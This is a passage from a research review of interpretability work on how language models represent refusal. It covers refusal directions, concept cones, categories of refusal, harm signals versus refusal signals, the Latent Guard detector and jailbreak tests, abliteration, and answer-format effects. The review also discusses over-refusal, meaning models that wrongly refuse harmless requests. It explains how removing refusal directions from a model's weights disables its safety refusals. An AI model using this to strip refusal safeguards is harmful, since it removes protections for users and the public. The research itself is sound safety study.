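A difference in means is calculated from two sets of activations, without considering what the model then writes. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. At each step they scored the vector on much the same three criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates: how well it suppressed refusal when ablated, how well it induced refusal when added, and how little its ablation changed answers to harmless requests.

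They tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Under ablation, the optimized directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions, and they did better on average when subtracted. They also had smaller side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the optimized directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. So, as Arditi and colleagues had suspected, other directions also control refusal, and some have smaller side effects than the difference in means.

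### Concept cones

If two directions each control refusal, the directions between them might as well. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, for which every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero,

suppresses refusal when ablated and induces it when added. They call such a region a concept cone. A one-dimensional cone is a single ray, and a two-dimensional cone is a wedge. If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the wedge contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). The λs can't be negative because moving backwards along one refusal direction would work against the others.

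To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have longer activation vectors, which leave more room for distinct directions. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 entries per vector, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

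Finding a concept cone does not show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. For example, a model could have activations with two entries and refuse whenever their sum exceeds 6. If a harmful request produces (5, 5), the model refuses. Ablating the first entry leaves (0, 5), so the model answers. Ablating the second entry, or any direction between the two, also brings the sum below 6. Adding five units of any of these directions to a harmless activation of (1, 1) raises the sum to at least 7, so the model refuses. These directions form a two-dimensional concept cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

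### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at the point of ablation, but a later layer can read the component along one direction and write along the other.

Ablating a direction v can change an activation's component along another direction r in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along v and 2 along r, and the next layer adds twice the v component to the r component. The r component then becomes 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, but ablating v first would leave it at 2.

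Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimized a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, so counting perpendicular refusal directions can overstate the number of separate mechanisms.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer under study. In the example, v and r would be independent only if no layer carried anything from one to the other, so that the component along r stayed at 2 with or without v. The formal definition compares cosines between activations and directions, whereas the example uses components.

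Wollschläger and colleagues added this criterion to their search and found several directions that suppressed refusal while barely affecting the difference-in-means direction or one another. Directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating one, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve suppression. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

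Their results show that refusal has several separate inputs, which is a somewhat weaker claim. In the imaginary model, the two entries are separate and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one, but there is still only one decision. Independent directions could likewise feed into a single decision in a later layer. The researchers also generated the search's target answers and refusals with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

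Gradient descent could also find directions that control a model but that the model never uses on its own. The researchers partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the prompt can weaken one of their independent directions, although that direction could still matter little for ordinary requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all concern harmful requests, but chat models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Several of the categories involve safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover questions that treat the model as a person, requests that leave out necessary information, questions with no definite answer, and tasks the model can't perform, such as transcribing a recording.

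In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The lowest value was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so random variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences between categories.

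Two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each were half shared and half specific. For example, if the first entry of a vector is the shared part and the other two are the specific parts, the cosine between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. The shared part may not be refusal, however. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that average affects all ten.

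Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, checked for a related artefact in Gemma 2 9B. They had found directions about 75 degrees apart for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", using the same neutral prompts as a baseline for both. When they compared the two kinds of request directly, without the neutral prompts, the activations were still easy to separate. This suggests that the shared baseline did not create the difference, although they used only ten prompts of each kind to find the directions.

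The similarity to expect by chance is also hard to estimate. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But activations don't spread evenly through the space. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured their spread in four other models, near the point where the answer begins, which is also where Joad and colleagues took their directions for Gemma. The activations there varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions. Two random directions in ten dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.3, positive or negative, so a similarity of 0.5 may be less remarkable than the number of entries suggests.

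### Adding and removing the eleven directions

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B answered a balanced set of 200 harmful and harmless prompts. When added strongly enough, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly every prompt. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal only modestly in Llama and had no clear effect in Qwen. Steering with randomly chosen SAE features had a much weaker effect, so the refusals weren't simply a reaction to any large disturbance.

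Refusal rates can't distinguish between directions once a model refuses everything, so results at moderate strength are more informative. At one such setting, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Some directions are evidently more powerful than others, but they lead to similar trade-offs. The crime direction produced refusal rates of 98% on harmful prompts and 66% on harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced rates of 100% and 66%, but required twice the strength.

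The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma attributed every refusal to its limits as an AI when steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it described the request as unclear in about three-quarters of its refusals. The pattern was less consistent in the other models. Llama, for example, most often cited safety when steered along the first direction.

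Khindkar and Povarova isolated this effect by adding the harmful-request direction to questions about the model itself, most of which Gemma refused with or without the addition. Matches for safety-related wording rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. The test had only ten prompts, and the list of safety phrases included "I cannot provide", which could appear in any refusal. The reverse test, which added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, changed the wording much less.

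Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often each model still refused requests in each category:

| Requests | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Leave out necessary information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Have no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
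| Need abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |

With the safety direction ablated, refusal rates for the non-safety requests were mostly between about 30% and 50%, while refusal of the two safety categories nearly vanished. Gemma's starting rate was 100% because the researchers chose prompts it had refused before the edit. The starting rates for Llama and Qwen are unknown, so their figures are harder to interpret. In Gemma, the edit stopped more than half of the refusals in every non-safety category. These refusals therefore seem to depend partly on something they share with safety refusals and partly on something else.

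Most of the directions for individual categories were poor at removing refusal. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 each stopped fewer than 5% of refusals on a mixed set of requests when ablated, although adding the same directions could make the model refuse nearly everything. A direction that combined all the categories worked much more broadly, which again points to a shared component.

### A shared core of features

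Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for this component. For each category, they ranked Gemma's SAE features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. They did this at three layers, each with 16,384 features, and kept the top 1,000 for every category. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The other listed features seemed to track particular subjects or styles of refusal, such as harassment, predictions about shares, or transcription.

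They conclude that refusal relies on a core set of features shared across categories, plus others specific to each category. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features, which would explain how they can point different ways and still have similar effects. Steering with a small group of the highest-ranked features also increased refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, so at least some of these features influence refusal.

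The overlap of nearly 90% may exaggerate the size of the core. In an SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used for one of these layers, only about 91 features are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that contribute little to any one refusal. The feature labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4 based them on the prompts that activated each feature most, and they sometimes changed with the prompt set. In the combined data, one feature seemed to represent communications intended to harm the public, but in another set it seemed to represent requests for unsupported media.

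Khindkar and Povarova's ablations give more direct evidence for category-specific features. Removing features associated with harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features associated with questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35%, but lowered refusal of harmful requests only to 95%. A model judge found that much of the second effect was a shift from formal refusals to deflections, so the ablation changed how the model declined more than what it disclosed.

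### How one direction can control many features

The best defence of the single-direction view is that one direction can control a behaviour to which many features contribute. Suppose the imaginary model's activations have five entries, and it still refuses when they add up to more than 6. A harmful request produces (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), which adds up to 10, so ablating one entry leaves 8 and the model still refuses. Adding 7 to any one entry of a harmless activation of all zeros also makes it refuse. Any single feature can therefore cause refusal even though ablating it alone doesn't prevent refusal, much like the category directions in Gemma.

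Ablating the direction in which all five entries are equal reduces the harmful activation to zero, and adding enough of it makes any request look like one to refuse. The five features are real and distinct, but one direction is enough to control the result. Arditi and colleagues made a claim about control, so finding several features does not refute it.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) argue from a direct test that a single direction can control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in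 both models.

They also found that calculating the direction in different ways could produce different directions that worked about equally well, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues. The two studies measure different quantities. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that gives control, while the dimension of a concept cone reflects how many perpendicular directions can each give control without the others. Refusal can therefore have both a steering dimensionality of one and a five-dimensional cone.

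Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to refusals that come from safety training. When they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion, the safety direction did little to suppress the refusals. Even five directions computed from pairs of refusing and helpful answers did not control them reliably. Ablation hardly worked in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent.

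This failure shows that the directions they calculated were inadequate, but a different method might find better ones. Refusing on instruction may also be a different behaviour from refusing for safety, since a model told to refuse is complying when it does so. Still, this result and the refusals that remained in Joad and colleagues' experiment are evidence against a single direction for every kind of refusal. A single direction also may not control safety refusals in larger and newer models. Young had little success with the plain difference-in-means edit on Gemma 4 31B.

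Differences in training might explain why studies of different models disagree. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. If nearly all the refusals in the training data begin with the same words, training changes the model's activations mainly along one line, and the representation of refusal becomes nearly one-dimensional. More varied openings can spread the change over more directions. The number of refusal directions would then depend partly on the developer's training data.

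Within a single model, the number of directions also depends on the type of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared a model's activations on harmful requests it refused with those on harmless requests it refused by mistake. It took substantially more directions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for the mistaken refusals. A single direction that controls refusal of harmful requests may therefore be a poor tool for correcting over-refusal.

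### Subject matter as a confound

A difference in means also captures differences in subject matter, so a refusal direction computed by comparing prompts about weapons with prompts about recipes could partly represent the subject of weapons.

Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to discuss yoga. If the direction encoded only subject matter, adding it would more likely have made the answer drift towards another subject. But the direction could still contain a topic component alongside whatever caused the refusal.

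Petrov obtained no working refusal direction in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* after matching harmful and harmless prompts by topic. Such matching, for example comparing requests for help with hacking with questions about network administration, should largely cancel out the difference in topic.

The experiment used Qwen 3.5 2B and 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. For each category, Petrov wrote harmless prompts on the same subject, such as relationship advice to match sexual content. He also used 400 general instructions that he did not match by topic. He computed several directions from the contrast between the harmful prompts and each harmless set, removed them from the weights and tested the edited model on ten harmful prompts, all of which the unedited model refused. The best edits based on the general instructions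 eliminated all ten refusals, but the model still refused at least nine prompts after every edit based on the matched prompts.

Petrov attributes the failure to the length of the matched difference, which was about a tenth that of the unmatched one. He argues that removing such a short vector changes the activations too little to matter. In his view, the topic component has no effect on refusal itself but makes the vector long enough for the edit to work.

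The standard edit first scales the direction to length one, so a short difference and a long one that point the same way produce exactly the same edit. Petrov's explanation can therefore hold only if his procedure left the vectors unscaled, and he doesn't say whether it did. If he scaled them, a more likely cause is random variation between prompts, which makes up a larger share of a short difference and turns it away from the true direction.

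One of Petrov's measurements makes this second explanation less convincing. He wrote 18 more pairs of prompts, each pair on a single topic, in which the model refused one prompt and answered the other, and checked how well each set of directions aligned with the difference. The average alignment was 68.9% for the unmatched directions and 60.2% for a version of the matched ones. A gap that small seems unlikely to explain the difference between complete success and complete failure, so scaling remains a plausible cause. The experiment also used only one small model of unusual design and ten test prompts, so it is weak evidence that refusal directions depend on topic, or that matched baselines fail in general.

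Joad and colleagues' data include a partial counterexample. They computed one of their directions from XSTest, whose safe prompts are deliberately worded like its unsafe ones. Adding that direction made all three models refuse almost everything. Removing it stopped most refusals in Qwen, roughly a third in Llama and almost none in Gemma. A difference in means can therefore affect refusal even when the two prompt sets have similar wording, although XSTest does not match subjects as closely as Petrov tried to.

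Topic could also explain why Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal. They used a language model to sort their prompts into 18 subjects and found that every refusal category covered many of them. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and the largest subject, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of the prompts. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences between categories, but it could explain some, because the mix of subjects varied by category.

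They then rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, and recomputed the directions for Gemma. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction increased refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites that turned non-safety prompts into safety prompts raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites had no measurable effect.

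The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing and not the topic, but only the first rewrite strongly supports this. They also made the comparison with the unsteered model, so it does not show how much of each shift came from rewriting the prompts and how much the original direction would have produced.

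## Studies of internal states: does the model still register harm when it does not refuse

When a chat model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, notes that a model that no longer represents the harm needs better safety training, while one that still does needs a repair to whatever turns that representation into a refusal. The researchers tried to tell the two cases apart using the models' activations but withdrew the attempt.

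The cases that Arditi and colleagues filtered out, harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, are more informative.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which comes after the template markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Attention lets both positions draw on the whole instruction, so the markers add no information about the request. Yet all three models refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers left the markers out, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes them.

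At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it answered. They then gave any other activation x the score

s = cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average),

which is positive if x lies closer to the harmful average. They used this score on harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. For these exceptions, a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal predict opposite scores:

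| Request | If the position tracks harmfulness | If the position tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | positive | negative |
| Harmless but refused | negative | positive |

At the last token of the instruction, the average scores followed the harmfulness pattern in all three models. None of the neighbouring tokens the researchers tried did so in all three. At the end of the full prompt, the scores followed the refusal pattern, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers.

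The groups of requests differed slightly between the two positions. For the earlier position, the researchers left out the closing markers to find harmful requests that the models answered, so that group may include requests the models refuse in normal use. It would not be surprising if those registered as harmful. A separate analysis of Llama 2 scored individual requests, averaging over layers. The harmless requests the model refused had low harmfulness scores, and many, but not all, of the harmful requests it answered had positive scores.

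### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. They computed a refusal direction the same way at the end of the full prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A changed judgement of harm or a direct push towards refusal could explain these refusals, as with the yoga example.

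The reply-inversion test makes these two explanations predict different answers. The researchers took a harmless instruction, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. An unsteered model should answer "No". If steering makes the model treat the instruction as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If steering only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No", because "No" is also a typical refusal word.

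For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The main results are for Qwen2, but the researchers report similar patterns with other models and other wordings of the question.

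The reply-inversion test is stronger evidence than clustering. Clusters show that an observer can read harmfulness from the activations, but the model might not use that information. In the test, the researchers changed the harmfulness signal and the model's stated judgement changed with it. The test also rules out some simple explanations. A direction that only promoted negative answers would have kept the "No". One that only promoted agreement could have produced "Certainly", but it would not have made Llama 3 refuse ordinary harmless requests.

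However, the two directions were not tested in the same way. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the instruction. Steering the last tokens pushes the model directly towards a refusal word, which could hide a change in its judgement of harm. The restricted version is the fairer comparison. It still supports their conclusion, since the refusal direction did not change the judgement there, but finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding two opposite effects.

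A later replication in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gave mixed results. Steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter test on Llama used vectors of equal length and compared them with random directions. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama.

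*HARC* (2026) is further evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It found that the two directions diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the same structure in five model families.

### How much refusal depends on the harm signal

Even if a model represents harm and refusal separately, refusal could still depend on the harm signal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. The experiment copied parts of the model's activations on one request into its run on the other and measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction.

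Copying only the harmfulness component produced about a third of the change in refusal that came from copying everything. Copying a broader set of up to 16 directions related to moral content produced 24%, although the same set accounted for 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. So refusal in this model depends partly on the harm signal but mostly on other inputs, and a request could register as harmful without causing a refusal.

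In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, which suggests that refusal draws on much of the same content as moral judgement. Models may differ in how cleanly they separate harm from refusal.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harmfulness scores of those requests, measured at the end of the instruction, hardly changed regardless of the number of examples.

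The end of the full prompt also retained more information than the clustering results would suggest. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared harmful and harmless requests that the model now answered alike. The difference between the two groups' average internal states at this position still worked as a refusal direction, with a slightly weaker effect after more training. Since the model was not about to refuse either group, this suggests that the position recorded more than whether a refusal was coming.

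*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a strict division between the positions, because the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, also carries detailed information about the kind of harm. A simple linear readout of that token could tell ten categories of harm apart. Its score for each category, the chance of ranking a random request from that category above a random one from outside it, ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate.

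Some evidence suggests the harm signal is less stable under fine-tuning than Zhao and colleagues found. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines a defence that preserves refusal when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful code. With the defence, the directions related to harmfulness stayed closer to the original model's, even though the method did not optimize for this. This suggests fine-tuning without the defence can rotate them. A rotated direction could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but a detector calibrated on the original model might lose accuracy.

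### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal. It compares a request's activations at the end of the instruction with averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It classifies the request as harmful if the resulting score, averaged over all layers, is above zero. Latent Guard uses activations the model already produces, so it needs no second model, but only people with access to the model's internals can run it.

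They compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B, testing both only on requests the chat model had handled wrongly: three kinds of successful jailbreak, harmless requests it had refused, and plainly harmful requests it had answered. The table gives the percentage of requests each detector classified correctly.

| Chat model | Detector | Jailbreak: added suffix | Jailbreak: persuasion | Jailbreak: template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
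|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

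Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. It checks only whether the harmfulness score is positive, so the table also shows how often each model registered harm in requests it failed to refuse. Of the harmful requests Llama 2 answered, 93.9% had positive scores. The figure was only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2, even though the researchers had enlarged the set of harmful examples to improve detection. These percentages depend on using zero as the threshold, which the researchers acknowledge may not be the best choice.

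Persuasive rewording seems to work partly by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Some of the reworded requests scored as harmless, while other jailbreaks mostly lowered the refusal score and left many harmfulness scores high.

Latent Guard did less well on material unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but classified only 35.3% of safe ones correctly. The other two versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected between 20.0% and 50.9% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same dataset raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%. The comparison covers only harmful categories, so it does not show whether the added examples increased false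 alarms.

### Does the signal survive abliteration?

No published study appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' measurements in abliterated models, so the claim that these models still register harm is an inference from related experiments.

The geometry makes it plausible that a model still registers harm after abliteration. If the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.1, ablating the refusal direction leaves a vector along the harmfulness direction with √(1 − 0.1²), or about 99.5%, of its length. But abliteration changes matrices throughout the model, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. Fine-tuning also changes the weights differently from abliteration, so a signal that survives one might not survive the other.

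The nearest direct test is in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. It removed the refusal direction from the weights of one layer in each of three models, a narrower edit than standard abliteration. Classifiers trained afresh on the edited models could still identify moral content perfectly. The models also judged 48 moral scenarios before and after the edit:

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Correct moral judgements |
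|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% to 0% | 75.0% to 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% to 0% | 87.5% to 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% to 47.5% | 75.0% to 60.4% |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen were no larger than those from removing random directions. Llama's judgement score fell much further than it did with random edits, which left it at about 74.7%. At half strength, the edit lowered Llama's score by 8.3 percentage points while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. The edit therefore affected Llama's moral judgement as well as its refusal. A newly trained classifier can show only that the information is still somewhere in the activations, not that the original harmfulness direction works as before or that the model uses it.

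In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B seemed to lose more than refusal after aggressive pruning of the weights linked to refusal. When explaining why requests were harmful, it gave irrelevant reasons such as spelling errors, ambiguity or cost. Pruning sets weights to zero and can do wider damage than removing one direction. The paper also found that largely different weights support generating harmful text, detecting harm and explaining it, so a model that explains harm badly may still detect it.

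Researchers could run a simple, direct test by scoring the same requests in a model before and after abliteration, then repeating the reply-inversion test on the edited copy.

### How the answer format affects refusal

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, changed the answer format of questions while keeping their hazardous content the same. They removed the options from a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to make open-ended versions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the open-ended versions about 10% of the time, and Qwen3 8B about 1%. Both models refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they had refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on the rest.

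To see where the difference arises, the researchers trained a separate readout to predict the model's next token from the activations at each layer. With an open-ended question, the probability of a word that begins a refusal grew gradually over many layers. With a multiple-choice question, that probability stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter rose sharply within a few layers.

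The refusal direction showed the same contrast in Llama. Open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction, while their multiple-choice versions had about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The effect was much weaker in Qwen. The researchers varied the prompt's wording and traced the loss of refusal to the instruction to reply with only a letter, not to the list of options.

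In Llama, they also disabled the ten attention heads (subunits of a layer's attention) that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although refusal remained unlikely in Llama and did not return at all in Qwen.

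These results suggest that refusal is part of preparing a response. The model had the relevant knowledge in both formats, but the activity linked to refusal formed only when it was preparing an open-ended answer. "Late" describes this step's place in the process better than its depth in the network, since in Llama the refusal word began gaining probability in earlier layers than the letter did. A small test of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also suggests this. Inserting text into the model's reasoning could change its decision in either direction, so the decision was not yet settled at the end of the prompt.

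Epifantsev and colleagues present their work as extending Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm and refusal, but they measured only the refusal direction. The multiple-choice format might also have weakened the harm signal. One way to check would be to compare harmfulness scores at the end of the question in the two formats, since the instruction to reply with a letter came before the question.

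### Harm, topic or wording

A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might track phrasing rather than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this in *False Sense of Security* (2025) using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. The accuracy of one Llama 3.1 8B probe dropped from 99.5% to 29.0% on a different set of harmful requests.

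Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these requests as malicious, and in the worst case labelled only 8% correctly. When the researchers rephrased these harmless questions, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect the usual phrasing of harmful requests in these datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest questions that sound alarming but are safe. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found a similar problem with single words, as "say", "top" and "stopped" were among those that most strongly activated its harm probes.

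Those results do not transfer directly to Latent Guard, because Wang and colleagues mostly read the last token at the last layer, while Latent Guard reads the end of the instruction at every layer. Latent Guard correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of its wrongly refused XSTest questions, but Zhao and colleagues had included other XSTest questions among their harmless examples. A question about strangling options may have scored as harmless partly because it resembled those examples in form. The bread test would be a good check on Latent Guard's signal.

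*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) takes the opposite view from Wang and colleagues. Its probes worked almost as well when trained on examples inserted into templates as when trained on the models' own messages, which the paper interprets as a sign that the probes detect harmfulness rather than formatting. This is stronger evidence against the objection that the probes respond to the frame around a request than against the objection that they respond to the wording inside it. The same study found that using only the last token was 20.5 percentage points worse on average than taking the highest score over the reasoning text, so results from one position can be a poor guide to results from another.

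It is harder to rule out that a harmfulness direction represents topic, because harmful requests concern harmful subjects. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category of risk in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They then subtracted different harmfulness directions while the model judged requests about hate and violence. Subtracting either the category's own direction or the one for adult content made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and the average over all categories in 52%.

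Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a fine-grained understanding of different risks, but it could also mean that the direction mostly represents a request's topic. The reply-inversion test doesn't distinguish between these interpretations, because a model that represents a question about room lights as being about violence would probably also say that the question could cause harm. Requests matched by topic, as in Petrov's experiment, would separate them better. The choice of data also matters. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), a study of smaller models, found that two datasets on the same subject gave consistently different results, and that a direction from an early layer did not transfer to late ones.

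### What "belief" means here

Zhao and colleagues call the averaged harmfulness score the model's "belief". By their definition, a model believes a request is harmful if its activations are closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The reply-inversion results partly support the term, since changing the signal can change the model's answers about harm. But people usually expect more of a belief, for example that it applies to unfamiliar cases and connects sensibly with other judgements.

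Harmful text often gets a low harmfulness score. In the hate category of the OpenAI moderation data, an antisemitic passage about capitalism was among the texts that the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard rated least harmful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the passage scored low because it was not an instruction, unlike the examples used to compute the averages. If so, the low score shows how little the passage resembled those examples, and Qwen2 might still have called it hateful if asked.

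## Comparisons of edited and unedited models: what else changes

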